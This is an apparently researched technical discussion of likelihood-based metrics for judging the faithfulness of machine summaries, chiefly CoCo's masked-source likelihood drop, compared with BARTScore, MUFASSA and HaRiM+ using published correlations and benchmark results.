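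Masking the source also doesn't remove text the model memorized in training. Xu and Durrett searched a public collection of web pages, of the kind used to pre-train language models, and found 512 of the 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test examples in it. A model trained on a summary might reproduce its words without the article, and CoCo would then score words the article supports as if they were guesses. Further training may remove some of this memorization. Given no article, the original BART continued "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie" with "Jenner", as in the real summary, at a probability of 0.99. The version trained to summarize gave a higher probability to "Min", presumably the start of "Minogue".

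### Different summaries, different masks

To rank two summaries by their CoCo scores, we have to assume that their drops are on the same scale. But each summary determines its own mask. Consider two faithful summaries of the Bergen item:

> A bridge near Bergen has closed.

> A bridge near Bergen has closed and ferries will carry traffic.

The first matches words only in the item's opening sentence, so a sentence mask hides only that sentence. The second also matches "ferries", "carry" and "traffic" in the last sentence, so the mask hides both sentences.

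The word "bridge" follows "A" in both summaries, and its probability with the full item is the same, say 0.80. For the first summary, the masked source still mentions ferries and traffic, and the model might give "bridge" a probability of 0.35. For the second, only the sentence about six weeks of repairs remains, and the probability might fall to 0.10. The drop is then 0.45 in the first summary and 0.70 in the second, although the word and its support are the same in both.

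An error can change the mask in the same way. If the summary says "Per Lunde found cracks" instead of "Ingrid Dahl found cracks", the mask hides the sentence about the contractor as well as the opening sentence. With less of the item visible, the drops for the summary's other words may grow, which would offset part of any penalty for the wrong name.

### When the preceding words give a token away

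The scoring model receives the same preceding words in both runs, so hiding the source does not change the probability of a word that is already predictable from them. After "Sadiq", for example, BART gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99 with the article, and the original language model also gave it 0.99 without the article.

Xu and Durrett measured how often this happens in summaries that BART generated for XSum articles. For each token, they compared the full summarizer's predictions with those of two models that did not see the article: the same summarizer and a BART model never trained on summaries. Neither closely matched the full summarizer for 69.6% of tokens, while both did for 17.6%. About half of these predictable tokens were prepositions and determiners such as "the", which CoCo largely avoids by counting only key tokens. But common nouns made up 13.5% of the predictable tokens, compared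 with 18.9% of all tokens, so roughly one common noun in eight was predictable without the article.

The preceding words can distort a score, as an example with names shows. The probabilities below are invented, and are for the right and the wrong name at the start of a summary that continues "found cracks".

| Name | First name, full → masked | Surname, full → masked | Average of the two drops | Drop for the whole name |
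|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid Dahl (right) | 0.70 → 0.001 | 0.98 → 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Per Lunde (wrong) | 0.05 → 0.002 | 0.98 → 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The mistake takes away most of the probability of "Per", because the model predicts "Ingrid Dahl" instead. But masking the source lowers the probability of "Lunde" after "Per" as much as it lowers the probability of "Dahl" after "Ingrid".

The right name still has the higher average, so CoCo could choose correctly between the two. But 0.50 is a high score for an error. The five supported words in the earlier lorry example averaged only 0.36, so a cut-off strict enough to reject "Per Lunde" would also reject many faithful words.

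The last column treats the name as a unit, multiplying the probabilities of its two words in each run before subtracting. With the full item, the product is 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.69 for the right name and 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.05 for the wrong one. The masked products are close to zero. This separates the names much better, but CoCo instead averages over tokens.

For a famous name, averaging can make a large effect look small. The drop for the start of "Sadiq" was 0.59, but "Khan" is nearly certain with or without the article, so the average drop over the two words is about 0.30. BART's tokenizer splits "Sadiq" into "S" and "adiq", and if "adiq" is also nearly certain in both runs, the average over three tokens is about 0.20. A name's score can therefore depend on how the tokenizer splits it.

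### Difference or log ratio

Another way to compare the two runs is to divide the probabilities and take the logarithm:

$$\log \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x')}$$

If $x'$ is empty, this is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the source, given the preceding words, which is how much knowing the source changes the token's log probability. This is exact only if the model's probability without a source equals its average over all possible sources. If the source is partly masked, the ratio measures what the hidden text adds to the visible text.

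The two measures can disagree about which token depends more on the source. These examples use natural logarithms:

| Full source | Masked source | Difference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 3.0 |

The first token counts about sixteen times as much as the second by difference, but the second counts about seven times as much as the first by log ratio.

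The difference favors tokens to which the scoring model assigns high probability when given the article, such as names and phrases copied from it. The log ratio instead favors tokens that the article makes many times more likely, even if they remain improbable, such as the rare synonyms that CoCo gives little weight.

The log ratio has its own weaknesses. A change from 0.000001 to 0.00002 also scores 3.0, though the model gives the token a very low probability in both cases and may estimate such small probabilities poorly. Log ratios also have no limit, unlike differences, so one extreme token can dominate an average.

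Log ratios also penalize swapped names less. In the example above, the item makes "Per" 25 times more likely even though it is the wrong name. The log ratios for the two words add up to 7.1 for "Per Lunde" and 10.4 for "Ingrid Dahl", so the wrong name gets about two-thirds of the right name's total. However, a name's total log ratio is the same however the tokenizer divides it, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

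Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, tested the effect of the logarithm in a related metric called FFLM. It uses LLaMA, a general language model, and combines three comparisons:

- the summary's probability with and without the article
- the article's probability with and without the summary
- the summary's probability after the article alone and after the article plus a copy of the summary

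CoCo uses logarithms to give more weight to changes in improbable tokens, since earlier research had linked such tokens to unfaithful content. Removing the logarithm lowered the Pearson correlation with human ratings from 28.3 to 11.5 on QAGS-XSUM, and from 27.0 to 19.7 on another set of XSum summaries. The effect was smaller on three sets of CNN/DailyMail summaries, where two correlations fell by 3.1 and 4.7 points and one rose by 0.6.

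We'd expect this pattern if scoring by differences undervalues paraphrase, because XSum summaries share fewer words with their articles. It is only indirect evidence about CoCo, since FFLM has a different scoring model, masks nothing and gives somewhat more weight to tokens that are likely with the full input.

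## Agreement with human ratings

When Xie and colleagues introduced CoCo in 2021, they compared its scores with human ratings on three sets of machine-written summaries. This experiment provided the first evidence that summaries with larger likelihood drops tend to be more faithful.

| Set | Summaries | Summarizer | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM | 235, of CNN/DailyMail articles | Bottom-Up | Share of sentences judged consistent with the article |
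| QAGS-XSum | 239, of XSum articles | BART | Share of sentences judged consistent with the article |
| SummEval | 1,200, of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles | Twelve abstractive systems | 1 to 5 |

In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) collected the two QAGS sets to test a question-answering checker, also called QAGS. A majority vote of three crowd workers decided each sentence's rating. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate each summary as a whole.

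CoCo used BART as its scoring model. The baselines included ROUGE and similar word-overlap measures, two question-answering checkers (QAGS and QuestEval), and FFCI, which applies measures such as ROUGE to the summary and the article instead of the summary and a human reference. No baseline used plain likelihood from a single run with the full article, so the study can't show whether subtracting the likelihood from the masked run improves on it.

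These are the Pearson correlations with the human ratings, as percentages:

| Metric | QAGS-CNN/DM | QAGS-XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 49.2 (QuestEval) | 20.0 (FFCI) | 38.0 (FFCI) |
| CoCo, sentence mask | 58.8 | 24.1 | 42.0 |
| CoCo, span mask | 57.3 | 18.7 | 43.6 |
| CoCo, token mask | 55.8 | 19.0 | 42.7 |
| CoCo, document mask | 55.3 | 19.6 | 41.2 |

With the sentence mask, CoCo beats every baseline on all three sets. Its largest lead is 9.7 points, on QAGS-CNN/DM, but its lead over the best baseline there is only 3.6 points by Spearman correlation.

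The QAGS checker also did much worse in this experiment than in its own paper. Xie and colleagues measured a correlation of 31.4 for it on QAGS-CNN/DM, where Wang and colleagues had reported 54.5, or 57.9 with 50 questions per summary instead of 20. The ROUGE-1 correlations in the two papers are nearly the same (29.0 and 28.7), so the difference probably comes from how each team ran the checker, not from the ratings. CoCo's lead on this set would be 4.3 points over the original 54.5, or 0.9 over the 57.9.

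### Changing the mask and the scoring model

On the two CNN/DailyMail sets, the choice of mask makes little difference. All four versions beat the best baseline, by at least 6.1 points on QAGS-CNN/DM and 3.2 on SummEval. The document mask doesn't target the relevant passage, yet it comes within four points of the best mask on both sets, so most of CoCo's agreement with the raters on these sets doesn't depend on the word matching.

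On XSum, only the sentence mask beats the best baseline. Xie and colleagues compared the four masks on the same summaries they used for the main result, so some of the sentence mask's advantage could be due to chance.

They also repeated the test with other scoring models, always with the sentence mask:

| Scoring model | QAGS-CNN/DM | QAGS-XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 58.8 | 24.1 | 42.0 |
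| BERT-based summarizer | 53.3 | 17.9 | 39.4 |
| T5 | 56.1 | 21.7 | 43.0 |
| PEGASUS | 59.0 | 19.8 | 43.4 |
| *Best baseline* | *49.2* | *20.0* | *38.0* |

CoCo again keeps its lead on CNN/DailyMail, though with the BERT-based model the lead shrinks to 4.1 points on QAGS-CNN/DM and 1.3 on SummEval. On XSum, it has no lead with two of the four models. Across both comparisons, two of the seven combinations of mask and model that Xie and colleagues tried on XSum beat the best baseline.

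BART works best as the scoring model only on XSum, where it also wrote the summaries. PEGASUS does slightly better on the other two datasets. BART may model XSum better, or it may favor its own output. Scoring XSum summaries from several systems with several models would help separate the two explanations.

### What a correlation of 0.24 amounts to

XSum summaries are one sentence long, so each rating in QAGS-XSum is either 0 or 1. Suppose that half of the summaries are faithful, and that CoCo's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the faithful and unfaithful ones. CoCo's correlation of 0.24 then corresponds to an AUC of about 64%, so it would rank the unfaithful summary above the faithful one in more than a third of random pairs. The best baseline's correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an AUC of about 61%.

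The samples are also small, and Xie and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Omitting them was normal at the time. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) noted that the field had no standard practice for calculating them, and found rather wide intervals for the metrics it examined.

With 239 summaries, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.36 for CoCo's correlation on XSum, which includes even ROUGE-1's 0.13. Comparing intervals is a crude test because both metrics scored the same summaries and so share some sampling error. But CoCo's lead over FFCI on XSum would be statistically significant by the conventional standard only if the two metrics' scores correlated at about 0.95 or higher, which is unlikely for such different methods. The 9.7-point lead over QuestEval on QAGS-CNN/DM would require a correlation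 of only about 0.56 or higher, so that lead may well be real.

SummEval's 1,200 summaries cover only 100 articles and come from twelve systems, so they provide less information than 1,200 unrelated summaries would.

### Recognizing the summarizer instead of the error

A more serious problem with SummEval is that most of its abstractive systems were almost always faithful, with average ratings between 4.25 and 4.96 out of 5, while two were much worse. GPT-2 without any training in summarization averaged 3.40, and Improve-abs averaged 3.27.

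Without using the text of the article or the summary, a metric could give 0 to every summary from these two systems and 1 to every other summary. Its correlation with the ratings would be at least 0.43, compared with 0.42 for CoCo with the sentence mask. The 0.43 minimum follows from the systems' averages and the limits of the five-point scale, however the individual ratings are distributed.

This shows that a metric could reach CoCo's result by picking up on anything that sets the two weak systems apart, without detecting a single error, though it doesn't show that CoCo works this way. One such difference may be new wording. Improve-abs was trained with a reward for novelty, and the likelihood drop tends to be small for words to which the scoring model gives a low probability even with the full article. Fabbri and colleagues found that, across systems, the average length of the passages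 a summary copies from its article tracks faithfulness closely (a rank correlation of 0.65). The strongest baseline on SummEval was FFCI with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the article.

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) describes this problem using FRANK, a set of 2,250 rated summaries from several systems. For two of the metrics tested, the trend between metric scores and human ratings was much steeper across all the summaries than within any one system's output. The paper therefore recommends partial correlations, which remove the differences between systems and datasets before measuring agreement. By that measure, no metric did well. The QAGS checker reached 0.13 on CNN/DailyMail and −0.02 on XSum, though on different summaries from those in its original test. Xie and colleagues report no partial correlations for CoCo.

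The two QAGS sets avoid the problem because each contains the output of a single summarizer. The correlation of 0.59 on QAGS-CNN/DM is therefore the best evidence in the study. But each article in these sets has only one machine summary, so they can't be used to test whether CoCo scores the better of two summaries of the same article higher.

### How reliable the ratings are

Noise in human ratings limits how well any metric can correlate with them. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between their crowd workers with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and found 0.51 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 for XSum. Combining three votes makes the ratings more reliable than a single vote, so a perfect metric could still reach correlations of roughly 0.87 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.78 on XSum, according to a standard correction. Dividing CoCo's XSum correlation of 0.24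 by 0.78 to adjust for the noise raises it only to 0.31, so noise explains little of the weak result.

The ratings also depend on what the raters read and how they were instructed. Raters found it hard to spot errors in XSum summaries because the articles lacked their opening sentences, so Wang and colleagues put those sentences back, and details that appear only there count as supported. Xie and colleagues don't mention whether CoCo received the same longer articles. If it didn't, some of its apparent mistakes on XSum were correct judgments about a shorter text. Raters also had to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent. That probably helps a metric based on likelihood, since a scoring model gives garbled words a low probability regardless of the article's content.

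Agreement among SummEval's experts was only 0.41 at first. It rose to 0.71 after another round, in which they could see one another's scores and reconsidered the ratings on which they differed most. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this process could pull ratings towards the average. They also had crowd workers rate the same summaries and found almost no correlation between the two groups' ratings. One summary ended a sentence with "camera camera camera" but contained no factual errors. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and the crowd workers gave it 3.2, apparently because of the repetition.

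Raters seem to agree more when they judge one sentence at a time. In a pilot for FRANK, they agreed more on single sentences than on whole summaries. With sentence labels, chance-corrected agreement was 0.58. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave raters arguments from language models for and against each sentence. Agreement was 0.67 on news and 0.58 over all types of text. The labels matched those of two expert examiners with a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 80% for an earlier benchmark.

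But even careful raters miss errors. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), annotators rechecked part of DeFacto, an existing set of labelled summaries, with a language model suggesting possible errors. The number of recorded errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

Raters also find errors that aren't there. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used language models to pick out doubtful labels among 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, then reviewed them by hand. They judged 6.7% of the examples mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. In their sample from AggreFact-CNN, a benchmark that includes SummEval summaries, the number of unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21. One cause may be that AggreFact-CNN counts a SummEval summary as unfaithful if any of the three experts gave it less than 5. The corrections also changed the study's ranking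 of checkers, moving MiniCheck from second place to fifth.

Some disagreements can't be settled until someone decides how much outside knowledge a summary may use. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give an example in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. An article said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected six green jackets, and a summary said that he had won the Masters six times. The two statements are equivalent only to a reader who knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket. About 9% of the sentences they labelled, all written by language models, needed outside knowledge of this kind.

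### Averaging over errors

Under a strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias* (August 2026), Zhang, Feng and Zhou asked whether people who give a summary a single label apply that rule or accept summaries that are mostly right.

Five language models judged every sentence in four benchmarks, and the judgments were combined into summary scores in two ways. Taking the minimum applies a strict rule, under which one unfaithful sentence gives the whole summary a 0. Taking the mean gives partial credit. If people follow the strict rule and the models judge accurately, the minimum should correlate better with the human labels. Accuracy matters here because a single false alarm changes the minimum to 0 but moves the mean only a little.

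On two of the benchmarks, the mean correlated better for all five models. Neither result is much evidence about the ratings behind CoCo. One of these benchmarks is HaluEval, whose creators treated reference summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful versions, so its labels don't come from raters. The other consists mostly of answers to questions, and more than half of the sentences checked by hand were fragments or too unclear to label.

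AggreFact-CNN is the most relevant of the four, since 399 of its 1,017 summaries come from SummEval. There the mean did better for only three models, and no difference was larger than about 0.02. The test also requires the models to misjudge fewer than 17.5% of sentences. The estimated error rates were 12% to 16%, but they came from only 25 summaries, and the upper ends of their confidence intervals were 22% to 26%. Zhang and colleagues write that the intervals stay below 17.5%, but their figures for this benchmark contradict that. They did find errors that raters had missed. All five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% of the summaries labelled faithful, and a manual check of 13 such sentences found that 10 were unfaithful.

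For CoCo, the effect doesn't depend on careless raters, because the ratings in its original test are graded by design. If one sentence in a three-sentence summary is false, its QAGS rating is 0.67, while the strict rule would give it 0. CoCo also averages over key tokens, so the false sentence lowers its score only partly. High agreement with such ratings suggests that CoCo can estimate how much of a summary is faithful, but it is weaker evidence that CoCo can pick out the summaries with no errors.

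When Zhang and colleagues split single sentences into separate claims, the mean again matched the human labels better, but the evidence is weaker. When all five models rejected a claim in a sentence that raters had accepted, a manual check supported the models in only 9 of 20 cases. In one of the nine, the sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 where the source had 21-0386. If CoCo counts only nouns and verbs, it ignores that number too, and some of its agreement with the raters would come from missing the same error.

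## What masking adds to plain likelihood

CoCo runs its scoring model twice on every summary, once with the full source and once with the masked source, and subtracts the second likelihood from the first. A plain-likelihood metric runs the model only once. Xie and colleagues never compared the two metrics, but Cao and colleagues did when they tested MUFASSA. They found that the subtraction helps considerably on XSum and hardly at all on CNN/DailyMail.

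### BARTScore

BARTScore is the best-known plain-likelihood metric, and *DiffScore* (May 2026) still used it as the main comparison for a new metric. To judge faithfulness, BARTScore measures how likely the summary is given the article. The same formula can also score a summary given a human reference, or score the reference given the summary to measure how much of the reference the summary covers.

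The accuracy of plain likelihood depends heavily on the scoring model's training. Yuan and colleagues tested it on 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The original BART scored the correct sentence higher in 68.4% of cases. Training on CNN/DailyMail raised this to 83.6%, almost the same as the human result of 83.9%, but further training on paraphrases lowered it to 78.8%.

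Yuan and colleagues also tried ignoring very common words and giving rarer words more weight, but neither worked better than weighting all words equally. CoCo, by contrast, needs to leave out very common words. On BARTScore's logarithmic scale, a word with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the total, whereas it would add nearly the maximum to an average of plain probabilities.

### The same summaries with and without subtraction

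Cao and colleagues used 1,335 summaries of XSum articles and 1,018 of CNN/DailyMail articles from AggreFact, a benchmark that labels each summary faithful or unfaithful. These summaries all came from summarizers built on large pre-trained models, and they include the 239 in QAGS-XSum and 400 from SummEval, so the test overlaps with CoCo's original test.

| Metric | What it subtracts from the full-source probability | AUC, XSum | AUC, CNN/DailyMail |
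|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | Nothing | 54.7 | 68.5 |
| CoCo, sentence mask | Probability with matching sentences hidden | 59.3 | 68.4 |
| Empty source | Probability with no article | 65.1 | 67.0 |
| MUFASSA | Probability with one of three altered articles | 64.8 | 69.2 |

On XSum, plain likelihood is only slightly better than guessing. CoCo improves on it by 4.6 points, and using an empty source instead of a masked one improves on it by 10.4. On CNN/DailyMail, CoCo scores 0.1 points below plain likelihood, even though it needs a second run.

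Cao and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If half the summaries in each set were unfaithful, the 95% margin on each AUC would be about three points, and a less even split would widen it. The metrics all scored the same summaries, so the differences between them are somewhat more certain than the individual AUCs. The ten-point gain on XSum is much too large to be chance and CoCo's 4.6 points are probably real, but the differences on CNN/DailyMail could easily be noise.

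The clearest comparison is between plain likelihood and the empty source, since both are simplified versions of MUFASSA. CoCo selects its words differently from either, which could account for part of its gain. The plain-likelihood baseline averages probabilities, while BARTScore averages their logarithms, so 54.7 and 68.5 are not exactly BARTScore's results.

### Why XSum gains and CNN/DailyMail does not

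Subtracting the masked-source probability can change the order of two summaries only if that probability differs between them. If hiding the evidence lowered every summary's average probability to 0.10, CoCo would equal plain likelihood minus 0.10 and have the same AUC. The subtraction therefore helps when unfaithful summaries get much more probability from the language prior than faithful ones do.

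Masking has little to correct on CNN/DailyMail because the summaries mostly copy the article. Cao and colleagues found that 99% of the words in BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries came from the article, and the average word belonged to a copied passage about 21 words long. On XSum, 76% of the words came from the article, and the average passage length was below two words. When a summarizer copies, a faithful word usually continues a passage from the article and is very likely, while a word that departs from the passage is less likely, so plain likelihood can already detect many errors.

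A simple measure of copying, which uses no model, can match CoCo's strongest result in its original test. In *HaRiM+*, Son, Park and colleagues (2022) scored summaries by how few of their four-word sequences were missing from the article. On QAGS-CNN/DM, this count had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings, slightly above CoCo's 0.59. On QAGS-XSum, it reached only 0.11.

XSum summarizers paraphrase more and often add details, and the scoring model gives such details high probability because it was trained on references that contain them. Plain likelihood therefore scores the unfaithful "Kezia" much higher than the faithful "make". Subtraction removes the part of the score for "Kezia" that the model would give it even with the source masked.

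Evidence is also harder to hide in XSum. Xu and Durrett gave BART the article's sentences one at a time and recorded the highest probability that any single sentence gave to the summary's next token. For three-quarters of tokens, this probability was at least 0.95 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with at least 0.69 on XSum. More of the words in XSum summaries depend on several sentences together or on the article's general topic, so a mask that hides only matching sentences is more likely to leave useful clues.

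### MUFASSA's three altered articles

MUFASSA sorts the summary's words into three groups and hides different evidence for each:

| Words in the summary | Altered article | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities and proper nouns | All named entities and proper nouns masked | The topic and the rest of the wording |
| Verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions | All words in random order | The vocabulary, but not who did what |
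| Other words, except very common ones and punctuation | Empty | Only the preceding words of the summary |

In the article about Kezia Dugdale, masking the names leaves words such as "shadow" and "secretary", which point to British politics. If the model predicts "Kezia" from the topic, its probability will drop only slightly. An empty article removes the topic too, so the same guess appears to depend on the source. Shuffling works better for "make" because it keeps the names and the topic but breaks up the sentence about who will decide what.

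Cao and colleagues also tried computing all three drops for every word and combining them. In this example, the average, the minimum and the maximum would each rank "Kezia" above "make". Over the whole benchmark, the maximum still worked almost as well as MUFASSA, with AUCs of 65.2 on XSum and 68.2 on CNN/DailyMail. The average reached 62.4 and 67.6, and the minimum only 53.5 and 51.3. The minimum probably fails because at least one altered article usually still contains enough information to predict a faithful word.

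They then replaced one or both of the special alterations with an empty article:

| Version | AUC, XSum | AUC, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Full MUFASSA | 64.8 | 71.2 |
| Empty article in place of masked names | 64.5 | 69.8 |
| Empty article in place of shuffled words | 65.3 | 69.9 |
| Empty article for all words | 65.1 | 67.0 |

On XSum, the three alterations together do no better than an empty article, which is surprising because guesses based on the topic should be most common there. On CNN/DailyMail they seem to help, but the paper gives two figures for the full metric, 71.2 in this experiment and 69.2 in its main results. Each figure fits the average printed beside it, so a single mistyped number doesn't explain the difference. If 69.2 is right, both partial versions beat the full one on CNN/DailyMail, and the experiment gives no reason to use all three alterations.

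### What a summarizer predicts without an article

Xie and colleagues avoided empty sources because they expected near-zero probabilities, which would leave nothing to subtract. The ten-point gain on XSum shows that Cao and colleagues didn't have this problem, but they had trained a second summarizer on the altered articles, so its training had included empty ones.

Xu and Durrett gave BART, an ordinary summarizer trained on CNN/DailyMail, the opening "Danny Welbeck was named man of the" without the article. It predicted "year" with a probability of 0.99. With the article, it predicted "match", also at 0.99. So the model can assign a word high probability without a source, as a language model would.

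But those predictions depend on the model's training. The original BART, which was not trained to summarize, gave "match" a probability of 0.99 with no article. The drop for "match" would be about 0.98 if the trained summarizer supplied the language prior, and about zero if the original BART did.

Son and colleagues needed a language prior for HaRiM+, which builds on a penalty that other researchers had designed for training translation models. The penalty discourages a decoder from relying too much on the words it has already produced. Write $p_t$ for the probability of the summary's token at position $t$ given the article, and $q_t$ for its probability from a language model without the article. The hallucination risk, HaRiM, is

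$$\text{HaRiM} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}(1-p_t)\big(1-(p_t-q_t)\big)$$

and the full metric subtracts it from the average log likelihood:

$$\text{HaRiM}^{+} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_t - \lambda\,\text{HaRiM}$$

with $\lambda = 7$. The difference $p_t - q_t$ is the likelihood drop with an empty source, so a small drop increases the risk. In the original penalty, $q_t$ came from a separate language model trained together with the main one. Son and colleagues instead gave the summarizer an empty source, consisting only of the markers for the beginning and end of a text. Across the summaries in FRANK, the HaRiM scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.997. On FRANK's CNN/DailyMail summaries, both versions also had a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with the human ratings.

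This shows that an empty source works within HaRiM. It is weaker evidence that the two methods assign similar probabilities to individual words, because both versions use the same $p_t$ and the factor $1-p_t$ limits the influence of $q_t$. If $p_t$ is 0.95, raising $q_t$ from 0 to 0.5 increases the risk by only 0.025.

Together, the experiments suggest that the concern about near-zero probabilities is unfounded for BART. Xie and colleagues' own results with the document mask also suggest this, since that mask hides every word of the source and still gave correlations close to those of the other masks on CNN/DailyMail.

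### Unfamiliar inputs

A probability can be well above zero and still be a poor estimate of the language prior. Hase, Xie and Bansal studied this problem in text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They examined scores that subtract a classifier's confidence on an altered text from its confidence on the original, the same calculation as CoCo's drop.

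They give the example of a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask symbol, which the model never saw in training, so its prediction depends largely on its design and settings rather than on the training data. The mask still causes the drop in this model, but the drop isn't purely a measure of what the model learned about the word.

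CoCo's masked articles are less foreign to BART than that, but some of the problem probably remains.

Hase and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding a damaged copy of each training text that kept only 5% to 50% of its words and was labeled with the same correct answer. Their classifiers became much more robust to missing words but lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy across six datasets. Cao and colleagues took a similar approach but trained a second model for the altered articles. This model learns to predict as well as it can from what is left, which is what a language prior should do, but some of each drop may come from differences between the two models.

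This training may also explain why an empty source beat CoCo on XSum. Cao and colleagues suspect CoCo's exact word matching, but their empty-source version differs from CoCo both in hiding the whole article and in using a model trained for that situation. When Xie and colleagues used the same ordinary BART for every mask, the order on QAGS-XSum was the opposite, with the sentence mask ahead of the document mask. Running CoCo's four masks with a model trained on masked articles would help settle the question.

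### HaRiM+ beside BARTScore

Son and colleagues compared HaRiM+ with BARTScore using the same BART model, trained on CNN/DailyMail. They report Kendall's tau, roughly the share of summary pairs that the metric and the raters rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Human ratings | BARTScore | HaRiM+ |
|---|---|---|
| FRANK, CNN/DailyMail | 0.413 | 0.424 |
| QAGS-CNN/DM | 0.470 | 0.478 |
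| SummEval, faithfulness | 0.197 | 0.251 |
| FRANK, XSum | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| QAGS-XSum | 0.072 | 0.076 |

Only the SummEval gain is large. The small lead on FRANK's CNN/DailyMail summaries was statistically significant, but Son and colleagues chose $\lambda$ mainly by its correlation with human judgments, so some of the advantage may come from tuning.

The lack of any gain on XSum seems to conflict with the results for MUFASSA. One reason may be that Son and colleagues avoided using a BART trained on XSum as their scoring model, because XSum's training data contained so many errors. Their model would therefore have assigned less probability to the details that XSum summarizers invent, leaving less likelihood to subtract.

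The formula is probably another reason. With the probabilities that Cao and colleagues give for an empty article, "Kezia" has a risk of 0.06 and "make" has a risk of 0.79. When we multiply these risks by 7 and include the logarithms, "Kezia" contributes −0.5 to the sum and "make" contributes −7.3, so the unfaithful word, "Kezia", gets a far better score. HaRiM+ reduces the penalty for words with a high full-source likelihood, which include confident inventions.

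Son and colleagues also compare HaRiM+ with CoCo, but their table swaps CoCo's Pearson and Spearman correlations. With the swap corrected, HaRiM+ has a Pearson correlation of 0.679 on QAGS-CNN/DM, compared with CoCo's 0.588. On SummEval's abstractive summaries the two are almost equal, at 0.415 for HaRiM+ and 0.420 for CoCo.

### A preference for the scoring model's own text

Son and colleagues used HaRiM+ to score five summaries of an article about Manchester City's 2–1 defeat by Crystal Palace. BART computed the scores and also generated one of the summaries.

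| Summary | HaRiM+ |
|---|---|
| BART's own | 3.70 |
| Human reference | 1.72 |
| Reference with the wrong player's name | 1.56 |
| Reference with "not" added | 1.53 |
| Unfaithful summary by another system | 1.03 |

The order looks sensible except for the top score, which goes to BART's summary. That summary says Yaya Touré stayed on the bench, but the article describes him getting City back into the game. Each planted error lowers the reference's score by less than 0.2, yet BART's summary scores 2.0 above the correct reference.

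BART's summary of an article about Spain losing to Holland also scored 1.0 higher than the reference, even though it changed Spain's "third straight friendly defeat" into a victory. For an article about a nine-year-old footballer, replacing the boy's name in the reference with that of a Barcelona player raised the score slightly, from 3.74 to 3.79.

Son and colleagues attribute the high scores of BART's summaries to the use of BART for both generating and scoring them. Copying may also explain part of the advantage. BART's summary of an article about obesity and army recruitment was almost entirely copied and scored 5.06, while the freely worded reference scored 1.63. Any summarizer trained on CNN/DailyMail would probably have given the copied text a higher score.

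*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) tested the problem more directly, for BARTScore and a similar score based on GPT-2. It found that such metrics can be biased towards the model they are built on, and that changing this model can change how the tested systems rank. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) found that the favoured text is not necessarily better. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) studies the question in language models that act as judges. It relates their judgments to the difference in ability between judge and writer, which matters because a stronger model may be right to prefer its own text.

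*On the Blind Spots* advises against scoring a system with the model it is built on, or comparing systems built on different models with a metric based on one of them, because the system that shares the metric's model may have an advantage. As a precaution, Xie and colleagues use a separate scoring model, but this doesn't fully meet the advice if the summarizer and the scoring model are both versions of BART.

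CoCo's subtraction should remove only part of the scoring model's preference. If the model tends to add lorries that the source doesn't mention, "lorry" will be likely with or without the mask, and the subtraction will cancel most of its advantage. But a preference for certain wordings of the source's content would remain. Suppose the model gives "closed" a probability of 0.60 and "shut" only 0.22 with the Bergen item, and both fall to 0.04 when the evidence is masked. The drop is 0.56 for "closed" and 0.18 for "shut", although the two words are equally faithful.

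### Comparing published correlations

Jia and colleagues ran BARTScore on both QAGS sets, so its results can be placed beside CoCo's. These are Pearson correlations, as percentages:

| Metric | Training data of the scoring model | QAGS-CNN/DM | QAGS-XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, from Yuan and colleagues | CNN/DailyMail | 73.5 | 18.4 |
| BARTScore, from Jia and colleagues | CNN/DailyMail | 67.3 | 8.0 |
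| CoCo, sentence mask | CNN/DailyMail for the first set, XSum for the second | 58.8 | 24.1 |

BARTScore leads on CNN/DailyMail and CoCo leads on XSum. But CoCo's lead on XSum may reflect its scoring model, which was trained on XSum, as well as subtraction. On CNN/DailyMail, the training data match, but BARTScore also uses logarithms and counts every token, so subtraction alone doesn't explain the gap. The two sets of BARTScore results also differ by 6 and 10 points, although both teams used a BART trained on CNN/DailyMail.

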